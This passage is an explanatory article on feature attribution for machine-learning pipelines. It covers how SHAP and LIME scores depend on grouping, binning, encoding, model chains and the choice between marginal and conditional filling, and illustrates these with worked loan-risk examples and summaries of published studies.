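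Programmers have run into the same problem. *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features*, an issue filed for the explanation library Alibi, proposes removing the option to sum. According to the issue, grouping the columns and wrapping the pipeline should give the same values, but the sums won't converge to them.

Seldon, the company that publishes the library, compared wrapping with grouping on census data. A logistic regression predicted income from 12 features, which preprocessing had turned into 49 columns. With the same 100 background rows, both methods ranked the 12 features in the same order by average importance over 26 people, and the values were very similar. This was a small test of a simple model, but the methods should agree here because each column came from only one feature, so replacing a group of columns had the same effect as replacing the raw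 value.

Groups can also contain several raw inputs. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, use the ordinary Shapley formula with groups of features as the players instead of single features. They suggest grouping features by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may be informative.

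Their car insurance example has 23 features in three groups: personal information, track record and car information. For one driver with ten points on his record and a licence revoked in the past seven years, track record considerably raised the predicted chance of a claim. The group score is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the points or the revoked licence mattered more. Strong effects in opposite directions can also cancel out within a group.

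Jullum and colleagues proved that summed and grouped scores agree when the prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because they use conditional filling. With marginal filling, it is enough that the prediction is such a sum.

They also simulated cases that break the conditions, using ten features. For linear models, the gap between the two methods grew as the features became more correlated, but multiplying pairs of features from different groups didn't widen it. That makes sense because each group contributes one feature to such a product and gets one share under either method. The same argument should apply to any interaction between two features, yet they report a large gap for a nonlinear model of this kind even when the features were independent. They estimated the expected predictions from 1,000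 random draws, so estimation error may explain part of this gap.

Grouping can't give each raw input its own score when a column is computed from more than one of them. The debt-to-income ratio, for example, depends on both debt and income. Putting all three in a group called "affordability" would give that group the full 35 points but wouldn't show whether debt or income mattered more. The tool in Microsoft Azure's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* makes raw explanations by aggregating the scores of columns that came from the same raw feature, and it generally supports only transformations of a single column. The guide recommends raw explanations for interpreting a model in terms of the original dataset, and separate column scores for seeing the effect of individual categories.

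### Passing scores back to the raw inputs

Equal splitting fails because it doesn't account for how T computes a feature. Better conversions use this information, which is easy to get for principal components because each component is a weighted sum of raw columns. The weights are called loadings.

The loadings alone are not enough to divide a component's SHAP value among the original features. Suppose a component is 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings, after scaling, and g lowers the risk by 10 points per unit of the component. An applicant is 2 units higher than the background person on income and 1 unit lower on savings. The component is then 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 higher, so its SHAP value is −4 points. Dividing those points in the ratio of the loadings gives income −1.7 and savings −2.3. The sign for savings is wrong, because the applicant's lower savings raise the risk.

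The correct division uses what each column added to the component's change, +1.2 for income and −0.8 for savings. Income gets −4 × 1.2/0.4 = −12 and savings gets −4 × (−0.8)/0.4 = +8. SHAP would give the same scores if it explained the whole pipeline. The match is exact because g is linear, and is usually only approximate when g is nonlinear.

*Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why such conversions are approximate. PCA usually drops the weaker components, and the remaining ones aren't enough to fully reconstruct the raw inputs. This is a problem for a tool that alters components and then has to convert them back to raw values. The wrapped pipeline is unaffected because the variation that PCA discards never reaches g.

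Nguyen and colleagues propose building PCA into the neural network. They set the first layer's weights to the PCA loadings, train the other layers with the first fixed, and then train all the layers together. SHAP can then explain the network in terms of its original inputs. If the first layer stayed fixed throughout, the network would be equivalent to PCA followed by a separate network, and running SHAP on those two steps as a single model would give the same scores. Training the first layer produces a different model, so this is an option for teams that haven't settled on a model yet.

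Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend the idea to longer chains, in which one model's output is another model's input. Their rule explains the last model first and then works backwards. For the loan example, it goes as follows:

1. Explain g. The ratio gets +30 and income gets +5.
2. Explain the ratio in raw inputs. Of its increase of 0.3, Shapley's formula attributes 0.225 to debt and 0.075 to income, or 75% and 25%.
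3. Divide the ratio's 30 points in those proportions, giving 22.5 to debt and 7.5 to income.
4. Add income's direct score of 5, for a total of 12.5.

With more background rows, the program repeats this for each row and averages the results.

Here the rule gives exactly the same scores as explaining f. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens when every model in the chain is linear. The ratio isn't linear in income, but the scores still match in this case because g is linear and step 2 used exact Shapley values.

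The result can be wrong when g is not linear. Suppose g adds 40 points if the ratio is above 0.3. The ratio gets all 40, and the rule assigns 30 of them to debt and 10 to income. But the difference in income never takes the ratio across the threshold, since it moves the ratio from 0.2 to 0.25 at the lower debt and from 0.4 to 0.5 at the higher debt. Explaining the whole pipeline therefore gives debt 40 and income 0. Boosted trees are built from thresholds like this, so the error is not unusual.

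The explanation can also miss changes that offset each other. If the background person owes 25 and earns 50, their ratio is 0.5, the same as the applicant's, so the ratio's score is zero and the rule has nothing to pass back. Explaining the original loan formula f would show that the applicant's smaller debt lowers the risk through the ratio by 11.25 points and the smaller income raises it by the same amount.

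The rule is most useful when no one can run the whole pipeline. A bank may buy a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another, and neither company wants to share its model. Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with data on home-equity credit lines. When they explained only the bank's model, the two purchased scores were among the most important features, but an applicant learns very little from that. Passing the attributions for those scores back through the companies' models revealed the importance of the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last missed payment. The companies would need to exchange attributions and use the same people as the background sample, but they could keep their models secret.

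Chen and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-ranked features and measuring how much the prediction changed. Their rule did about as well as the best general methods and ran much faster. They still recommend it mainly for debugging and finding leads to investigate. Two pipelines that always make the same predictions can get different scores under this rule, so for high-stakes decisions they suggest exact methods or transparent models where feasible.

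### Explaining in named concepts

Sometimes neither the raw inputs nor the model-ready features suit the reader. When an autoencoder summarises 40 columns of account history, for example, the team might prefer a score for "payment reliability", as the instructors in Zytek and colleagues' projects preferred "participation" to separate counts.

The model doesn't take payment reliability as an input. To use SHAP or LIME on this concept in the usual way, a program has to turn each altered reliability value back into a row that the model can process. Many different account histories could have the same reliability, so there is no single row to choose.

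de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, use a learned approximation. One network encodes an image as a short list of latent features, ideally with a recognisable meaning for each. SHAP mixes the features of the explained image with those of other images, a second network decodes each mixture into a new image, and the model predicts from that.

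They checked this on artificial images of simple shapes. The model was a rule that classified each image by the number of white pixels in its top half. The explanation correctly gave most of the credit to vertical position and size, and almost none to shape, rotation or horizontal position.

The method depends on a good set of latent features. For handwritten digits, one feature mixed stroke thickness with hole size, and de Mijolla and colleagues warn that such mixing can corrupt an explanation. The decoder can also introduce errors. SHAP explains the prediction for the reconstructed image, which may differ from the prediction for the original, so a user should compare the two predictions before relying on the scores.

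Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, avoid the need for a decoder. Their method needs only a one-way function from the model's inputs to the concepts:

1. Mix the case with background rows in the model's own inputs, run the model on the mixtures, and translate each mixture into concepts. This gives a reference table of concept values and predictions.
2. Mix the case with the background rows again, this time in concepts.
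3. Estimate the prediction for each concept mixture by averaging predictions from the reference table, with more weight on entries that have similar concept values.
4. Compute SHAP scores from these estimates.

The scores therefore describe a smoothed version of the reference table, and the model never runs on the concept mixtures. The method assumes that accounts with similar concept values get similar predictions. If two accounts have the same "reliability" but the model gives them very different predictions, the average hides the difference.

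Bitton and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained a logistic regression on eight numbers to predict whether the first four had a larger sum than the last four, and it was 98.2% accurate. They used the eight principal components as the concepts. PCA is fully reversible when all eight are kept, so ordinary SHAP could compute the correct scores for comparison. As a naive baseline, they ran SHAP on the original eight numbers and then applied the PCA transformation to the scores.

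Bitton and colleagues measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. With 200 background rows, Latent SHAP averaged 0.93 over 500 test cases. They describe the naive baseline's performance as "very poor". That isn't surprising, because the baseline applies PCA, a rule for converting data values, to SHAP scores, which are shares of a prediction. The conversion isn't even guaranteed to preserve their sum.

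When Bitton and colleagues added noise of less than 15% of each concept's standard deviation to the concept values, the cosine similarity fell to between 0.78 and 0.9 with more than 100 background rows. Real concept values are likely to be noisy, particularly if another model assigns them. The test was also easy, because the problem was nearly linear and the concepts together contained all the information in the inputs. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so scores that were all twice as large as they should be would still get a 1.

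The second test used a network that judged the attractiveness of celebrities in photographs. Another network labeled the photographs with 39 concepts, such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup", with an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of true cases found) of 82.7%. There was no known correct explanation to compare the results with. The overall scores resembled the correlations between the concepts and attractiveness in the data, but that would also happen if the network relied on something else that tends to accompany heavy makeup. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" dropped from seventh place to outside the top nine when the background set grew from 50 to 150 images.

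An explanation stated in terms of concepts can show how predictions vary with a concept. It takes a separate test to determine whether the model uses that concept or only something related to it.

### Putting readable values next to the scores

If the model-ready features are only rescaled or encoded versions of the raw inputs, a program can often keep the scores and change only the labels. For example, if a model receives an age of 52 as 1.0 and SHAP gives that column +3 points, the display should show "age 52: +3". Amoukou and colleagues proved that smooth, reversible re-encoding of a feature, such as taking its logarithm or changing its unit, leaves its Shapley value unchanged as long as the model is rewritten to make the same predictions. Retraining on the re-encoded data, however, can produce a different model with different scores.

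LIME slopes need more care because they are in points per unit of the feature. If LIME reports 6 points per standard deviation of age and the standard deviation is 12 years, the slope is 0.5 points per year. Changing the displayed age from a standardized 1.0 to 52 years but leaving the slope at 6 would mislead readers, who could take it to mean 6 points per year.

For a one-hot category, the program should show "region: south" with a single grouped score. Relabelling only the "south" column would leave out the scores of the other region columns, which can be nonzero even when the columns' values are 0.

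A ratio can't be converted back to a single raw value, but the display can show the values it was computed from, as in "debt-to-income ratio 0.50 (debt 20,000, income 40,000): +30". The reader can then check the ratio against the record, while the score still applies to the feature that g received. If T filled in a missing income, the display should mark it as an estimate, since a reader would otherwise assume the applicant reported it.

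## How binning and encoding change the explanation

Rescaling a column leaves its SHAP score unchanged if the predictions stay the same, but binning a number or merging categories discards information. If the ages 30 and 40 both become "under 50", the model can't distinguish them, and the scores usually change.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of Ann, a rejected loan applicant who is 30. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's predicted risk of default falls by 0.5 points per year of age, and that the background data contain people aged 30, 40, 40 and 50. Their mean age is 40, so SHAP gives Ann +5 for age. Now suppose a preprocessing step replaces every age under 50 with that group's mean, 36.7. Ann's score falls to +1.7 because the age the model receives for her is closer to 40, and a 40-year-old's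 score rises from 0 to +1.7. Their predictions change by the same amounts as their scores, because the model now receives a slightly wrong age for both people.

### Retraining the model on binned ages

To measure the effect on real data, Hwang and colleagues used records of 46,144 people in Virginia from a 2018 US census survey. An XGBoost model used eight features to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They cut age into bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and trained a new model on each version. They compared each model's SHAP scores with those for a model trained on exact ages.

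For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped 3 to 5 places. With more bins, age had a higher average score and ranked first for a larger share of people.

A move of 20 places is impossible among eight features, so the ranking presumably includes the columns that one-hot encoding produced. Many of these columns are likely to have tiny scores, and age could pass a dozen of them with only a small change in its score. The drops of 3 to 5 places from the top are more worrying, since people tend to read the top of the list.

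Any accurate explanation would show part of this effect. Five equal bins over the ages 17 to 94 are each about 15 years wide, so the model receives the same age value for an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old. If their incomes differ, a retrained model has to predict the difference from other columns, such as hours worked. It may therefore use age less, in which case a lower score for age would be correct. The experiment changed the model and the representation together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the change in scores.

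The paper also doesn't report how much the ranks change when only the random seed changes. This matters because Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that reruns alone can reorder the top features on the same kind of census data.

### Merging and encoding categories

Hwang and colleagues ran similar tests on race, starting from four categories: White, Black, Asian and Other. Separating any one category from the rest lowered the average score for race. Merging the White category with the Black or Asian category could bring it close to zero. The model may have changed here too. If its predictions depend on a difference between White and Black people, merging those categories removes that difference from the data.

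But some of the drop may come from the way they scored race, which was to one-hot encode it and sum the scores of its columns. As the region example in the previous section showed, a category that enters as several columns gets several shares of any joint effect. Going from four columns to two could therefore lower the total even if the model relied on race just as much.

*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021) measured how often summing changes the ranking. They trained a random forest on four categorical features from UCI Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, and explained 5,000 predictions both by summing the Shapley values of each feature's columns and by treating those columns as one player. The two methods ranked the features differently in 10% of cases, even though the model and encoding were the same. For one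 person, education looked important under summing but unimportant under grouping.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends the Owen value for marginal filling. The Owen value is a variant of the Shapley value that accounts for groups of features. Owen values for the separate columns add up to the category's own score, so a team can show both each column's score and a correct total.

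Some changes of encoding do not make explanations worse. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data with known feature effects. They trained neural networks on it with three ways of scaling numbers and four ways of encoding categories, and repeated each setting 200 times. The SHAP-type methods correlated highly with the true effects in every setting. Methods that compare each feature with zero did worse when zero was not a natural middle value, for instance when the encoding numbered the categories.

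This is reassuring about the shape of an effect, such as which ages raise the prediction and which lower it, but less so about rankings. Koenen and Wright correlated the scores with the true effects one feature at a time, so the correlation would be the same even if all of one feature's scores were twice as large as they should be. Their simulated features were also uncorrelated and had no joint effects, so the problem with summing could not arise.

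### Binning in front of a frozen model

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on UCI Adult to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed and binned age before passing it to the model. Patel used 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. For example, three equal-width bins replaced all ages under about 41 with 29.2, while three equal-count bins replaced all ages from 44 to 90 with 67.

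Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people under each version with LIME and with KernelSHAP, the general-purpose form of SHAP, which estimates the scores from a sample of coalitions. The forest received 106 columns after one-hot encoding, but both tools explained the 12 features that existed before it. Otherwise, occupation alone would have had 15 scores. Patel also switched off LIME's own binning, which by default would have binned age even in the version meant to have exact ages.

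Both tools draw random samples, so their scores change a little between runs. Patel measured how much rerunning the tool, with nothing else altered, changes an explanation, and divided the effect of binning by this noise floor. A ratio above 1 means binning changed the score for age by more than a rerun typically does.

| Version of age | KernelSHAP, ratio to noise floor | LIME, ratio to noise floor | Predicted class flipped |
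|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width bins | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 equal-width bins | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 equal-width bins | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3 equal-count bins | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 equal-count bins | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 equal-count bins | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six versions, and LIME's did in two. When Patel rescaled the scores to shares of the whole explanation, LIME's median stayed above its floor only with three equal-width bins, so LIME's result for the other version is fragile.

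The ratios show whether an effect is detectable, not whether it matters. KernelSHAP's floor is about 0.04 percentage points of predicted probability, so the ratio of 59 means a typical shift of 2.2 points, and the ratio of 2.4 means a shift of 0.09 points, which hardly anyone would care about. Three bins are very coarse for all of adult life, and with ten bins the effect nearly disappears.

Patel used the same random draws when comparing binned with exact ages, while the noise floor compares different draws. A low ratio for LIME, such as 0.1, means that the effect of binning is small compared with the variation between runs. It doesn't mean that binning age makes LIME more stable or has no effect on it.

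Ordinary validation would not have revealed these changes in the explanation. The forest's AUC was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.909 with binned ages. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same while binning changed the SHAP score for age more than 95% of reruns did.

### Why this does not show a fault in SHAP

It is tempting to conclude that SHAP gives unstable explanations of a stable model. Patel shows why that doesn't follow. Write T for the step that bins age, g for the frozen forest, x for the person and B for the background data. Then

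KernelSHAP(g∘T, x, B) = KernelSHAP(g, T(x), T(B))

where g∘T is the pipeline that bins first and then predicts. The left side explains the binned pipeline for the original person. The right side explains the unchanged forest for a person with a binned age, compared with background people who also have binned ages.

The two sides are equal because each row that SHAP sends to the model takes some columns from the person and the rest from someone in the background data. For example, Ann's row might keep her age of 30 and take everything else from a background person. The program can build this row and then bin its age, or bin both people's ages and then build the row. The forest receives the same row either way. Because this is true of every row, the predictions and the SHAP scores are also the same. Patel checked 12 people under two versions of age, using the same coalitions on both sides,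 and found a difference of exactly zero.

The argument holds for any T that handles each column separately. It fails for a debt-to-income ratio, because combining one person's debt with another's income can produce a ratio that neither person has. That is why raw inputs and model-ready features gave different scores for the loan applicant in the previous section.

So in Patel's experiment the forest received different data, and SHAP may have described its response correctly. A SHAP score can change even when the prediction doesn't. For example, a person aged 67 still has a binned age of 67 under the three equal-count bins, so the prediction is unchanged. But background people aged 44 and over now count as 67 too, so age no longer sets this person apart from them, and the score for age should change.

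No such identity holds for LIME. LIME draws the ages of its altered copies from the spread of the original training data and fits its linear model to those unbinned ages, but the predictions come from the pipeline that bins them. It therefore fits a straight line to predictions that change with age only at the bin edges. If the program binned the person's data and the training data first and then explained the forest alone, the copies would have a different spread of ages and the forest would respond to each exact value. Patel ran both versions and got different coefficients.

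This means that the two tools weren't solving the same problem, which makes LIME's smaller response hard to interpret. Patel offers three possible reasons for it:

- SHAP scores have to add up to the prediction minus the average, so any change in the output must show up in some feature's score. LIME's linear model can absorb it in the intercept.
- A straight line across several bins smooths out the steps.
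- LIME's random variation may hide an effect of similar size.

The first has some support. People whose predictions changed more also tended to have larger changes in their SHAP score for age, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76, while for LIME the correlation was only about 0.1. But the experiment is not conclusive. Patel suggests repeating it with narrower LIME kernels, because a line fitted within a single bin would have no steps to smooth out.

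LIME's own measure of fit did not reveal the change in the explanation either. This measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear model reproduces on the weighted copies. Its median was 0.545 with exact ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 with every set of bins, including the coarsest, where the coefficient for age clearly changed. A value of 0.545 is also not very good, because it means the linear model missed almost half of the variation. Switching LIME's default binning back on raised the median to about 0.62.

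### Why the rankings moved in one study and not in the other

Patel found that the top three features had a median overlap of 1.00 under every set of bins, for both tools. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues' findings, but the two studies differ in almost everything that affects a ranking.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Model | XGBoost, retrained for each version | Random forest, frozen |
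| What the ranking counts | Probably encoded columns | 12 whole features |
| How the results are summarized | Largest moves, and common drops where age ranked first | Medians over 120 people |
| Variation between reruns | Not reported | Measured |

Retraining probably explains part of the gap. In a side experiment, Patel trained a second forest on binned ages and explained predictions for 60 people. The typical shift in SHAP's score for age was 2.0% of the whole explanation, about twice the shift for the frozen forest with five equal-count bins.

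The summaries matter at least as much. A median overlap of 1.00 means that at least half of the people kept the same top three, but the top three may have changed for a minority. Patel also reports rank correlations of at least 0.979 between the old and new orderings, where 1 means no change. Moving one feature by two places in a list of twelve is enough to give 0.979. Under the three equal-width bins, age's rank changed for 80% of people with SHAP and 62% with LIME. Hwang and colleagues tracked age in particular, including among people for whom it had ranked first, the group in which a drop is easiest to see.

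Binning a feature can change its rank in an explanation even when the model stays the same. Hwang and colleagues binned age into 12 intervals without changing the model, and age fell from first to fifth place in one person's explanation. They chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that such a drop can happen, but not how often.

I think moderately fine bins in front of an existing model will seldom change a shortlist of the top features, but they can change how large a score looks. Coarse bins and retraining can change both. I base this on one feature in each study and two rather similar census datasets, so it may not hold for other models.

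### Checking the effect of the representation

The check that follows from these experiments is cheap by comparison with building the model:

1. Record the representation along with the explanation. This includes the bin edges, the merged categories and the value that stands for each bin. When Patel replaced midpoints with medians for five equal-width bins, SHAP's shift grew by about a third.
2. Rerun the tool on the unchanged pipeline with several random seeds to get the noise floor.
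3. Explain the same cases under another representation that the team could reasonably have chosen, such as ten bins instead of five.
4. Compare the shift with the noise floor, then look at its size in units of the output and at how far the predictions moved.

If the alternative representation requires retraining, the team should also retrain the model on the original one with new seeds. Otherwise, the team may mistake variation between training runs for an effect of the bins.

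For LIME, the record should include how the program bins features, because not every version uses the default four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg mention one implementation that chooses its bins separately for each case and another that doesn't bin at all. Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ even without random variation.

The explanation given to an applicant should use the same representation as the deployed pipeline. If the lender's model receives exact ages, an explanation computed on binned ages describes a pipeline the lender doesn't use. People can also deliberately choose bins or categories that make a sensitive feature look unimportant, so auditors have good reason to ask for the record in step 1. If age ranks first among the reasons for a refusal with five bins but fourth with ten, the lender shouldn't tell the applicant that age was the main reason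 without investigating the model further.

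## Correlated features and the values that stand in for absent ones

Feature construction often keeps the original columns alongside the new ones. A model may receive debt, income and the ratio of the two, or a daily reading and its five-day average. These columns are correlated, and debt and income determine the ratio exactly. SHAP and LIME change some columns while keeping others fixed, so they can produce combinations of values that never occur in real data.

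### Rows that no applicant can have

Take the loan formula from before, risk = 100 × ratio − 0.5 × income + 30, and suppose the final model g also receives debt as a third column. The applicant owes 20 and earns 40, and the background person owes 10 and earns 50. To explain g, SHAP mixes the two people's columns in eight ways:

| Kept at the applicant's value | Debt | Income | Ratio in the row | Debt ÷ income |
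|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 50 | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ratio | 10 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| debt | 20 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| income | 10 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| debt and income | 20 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| debt and ratio | 20 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| income and ratio | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| all three | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The arrow in the first row marks the switch from the applicant's ratio to the background person's. Only the first and last rows, which describe the two real people, have a ratio that matches the debt and income. No one can owe 10, earn 50 and have a ratio of 0.5, yet the model's output for that row counts towards the scores.

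Outputs like this can determine the whole explanation. Suppose one version of the model uses the ratio column but not debt, and another calculates the ratio from debt and income instead of using the column. For any real applicant, both predict the same risk. But SHAP gives the first version +30 for the ratio, +5 for income and 0 for debt, and gives the second +22.5 for debt, +12.5 for income and 0 for the ratio. The two versions differ only on impossible rows, which don't appear in the training data, so a flexible model such as boosted trees can predict almost anything for them without losing accuracy.

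LIME has the same problem. Its default version for tables picks a bin for each column independently, so it might combine a debt between 5 and 10 and an income between 50 and 60 with a debt-to-income ratio between 0.5 and 0.8, even though the largest possible ratio for those ranges is 0.2. Weighting the copies by proximity doesn't help much, because a copy that differs from the applicant only in its ratio counts as one of the closest, even if that ratio is impossible.

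### Marginal and conditional filling

Marginal and conditional filling are two ways of defining v(S), the model's output for a coalition S. Write x_S for the explained case's values of those features and X_R for the values of the rest, drawn at random. The definitions are:

- Marginal filling: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Conditional filling: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Marginal filling takes each set of absent values from a single background row, so it breaks only the link between kept and absent features. Conditional filling averages over the absent values of people who share the kept values. If the kept value is a debt of 20, it uses the incomes of people who owe 20. Many papers call marginal filling interventional and conditional filling observational.

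Conditional and marginal filling agree when the features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice between them as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation. It is also easy to make without noticing. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but approximated it with marginal filling, assuming that features are independent.

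The difference is clearest when one column is a copy of another. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model doesn't use x₂. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, both have a mean of 0, and the explained case has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Features present | v with marginal filling | v with conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When only x₂ is present, the two methods fill in x₁ differently. Marginal filling draws x₁ from the background, where it averages 0. Conditional filling uses only rows with x₂ = 1, and in those rows x₁ is also 1.

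With marginal filling, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never adds anything, so the scores are (1, 0). With conditional filling, whichever column comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives scores of (0.5, 0.5).

Each additional copy of a feature lowers its conditional score further. Suppose the model is x₁ + 0.4 × x₃, where x₃ is independent of x₁ and also equals 1 for this case, with a mean of 0. If the table contains x₁ and three copies of it, each of the four columns scores 0.25. The feature x₃ scores 0.4 and ranks first, although it contributes less than half as much as x₁ to the prediction. A feature search that produces many near-copies of income could lower income's rank in the same way, even if the model ignores the copies.

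### The case for each filling

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal filling on causal grounds. A model computes its output from its inputs, so finding out what one input does means setting it by hand and leaving the others alone. Observing a value is different, because learning that an applicant has a large debt also gives information about the applicant's likely income. The argument concerns only the numbers fed to the model, so it requires no assumptions about causes in the outside world. On this view, the score of 0.5 for the unused copy is a mistake that better estimates of the conditional distribution would not correct.

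*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports the same problem in a lasso model of diabetes progression. The model used three of ten features, but conditional filling gave nonzero scores to the other seven. One of the seven was sex, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded that the model relied on it.

They prefer a method they call Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from a single chosen row. It always gives a score of zero to columns the model doesn't use. But the loan table above uses this method too, and six of its eight rows are impossible.

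*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues for conditional filling. In its view, v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S, and the conditional average is the guess that minimizes expected squared error. Features in real data are rarely independent, so marginal filling can give a very different answer. If the conditional distribution is correct, conditional filling also avoids impossible rows, so the two versions of the loan model would get identical scores.

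Both groups ran simulations that favoured their own side, but these can't settle the dispute because each group measured how well the methods computed the quantity it already preferred. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took a feature's weight times its distance from the mean as the correct score, which is exactly what marginal filling gives for a linear model. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley value as correct. In their test with a linear model and three normally distributed features, ordinary KernelSHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

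*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice between marginal and conditional filling depends on the question. Marginal filling is "true to the model" because it shows which inputs the model responds to. Conditional filling is "true to the data" because it also credits features that carry information about those inputs.

They illustrate the first with a logistic regression of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP score and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was close to guaranteed, since a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the change from setting it to its mean. The result still matters to an applicant, because changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot change the decision.

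Their second example used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a lasso to predict it, and ranked the genes by average SHAP score. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes than marginal filling did. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional filling gives the dropped genes some credit. But marginal filling worked about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional estimates took six hours on a laptop.

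Kumar and colleagues were more pessimistic in a 2020 paper on Shapley-based feature importance. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Kumar's group saw the existence of two approaches as an irreconcilable problem for this use of Shapley values. That seems too strong if the reader has a definite question, but it is a fair criticism of an explanation that reports "the SHAP values" without saying which kind they are.

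Neither way of filling in absent values shows what would happen if an input changed in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses cases in which changing one input also changes another, and separates a feature's direct effect from its indirect effects. The method requires knowing how the features influence each other, which is usually hard to find out. For a constructed feature, however, T provides part of that knowledge, which is why the raw-input scores for the loan pipeline already included income's effect through the ratio.

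### Why conditional scores are hard to compute

Conditional filling requires the distribution of the absent features given the kept ones for every coalition, and 20 features have more than a million coalitions. These distributions are usually unknown, so a program has to estimate them from the data.

If only exact matches count and no one else has the applicant's exact income or exact debt, keeping either value leaves only the applicant's own row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when this is true of every column, all features get the same score, regardless of the model. The first feature added is credited with the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average, and each feature comes first in equally many orderings. Including near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

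Aas and colleagues tried several ways to address the problem. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which the conditional distributions have a known formula. Another uses each feature's own distribution and assumes a normal pattern only for the dependence between features. A third weights the training rows by their similarity to the explained case on the kept features. The third worked well when only a few features were kept, but did worse than the other two when more were kept, because close matches become rare. They therefore also combined the methods, using similar rows when up to three features were kept and a normal assumption when more were.

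A newer approach uses pretrained networks such as TabPFN, as in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). It may improve the estimates, but it uses one opaque model to explain another.

When a feature follows an exact formula, such as debt ÷ income, an estimator that doesn't know the formula can still produce impossible rows, although less obviously impossible ones. For example, it can fill in a ratio of 0.43 for someone whose debt and income imply 0.5. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) considers a compromise that accounts for how probable each row is. But the scores then sum to a difference in the product of prediction and probability density, which is much harder to explain to an applicant than a difference in risk.

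### A theorem about rankings of correlated features

Correlated columns can also make explanations change when a team retrains its model, even if the predictions stay the same. In the example with a copied column, the models x₁, x₂ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ make the same predictions, so there is no reason in the data to prefer one of them. Marginal filling gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for the third.

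Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general theorem about this situation. It concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, such as the average size of its SHAP scores across many people, instead of its score for one prediction. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
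- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

Stability here requires more than a ranking that stays nearly the same from one run to the next. The theorem also assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

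To prove this, suppose debt is more important than the ratio in model A and less important in model B. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say debt. A stable ranking keeps debt first for model B. But a ranking faithful to model B has to put the ratio first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works with the models swapped if the ranking puts the ratio first.

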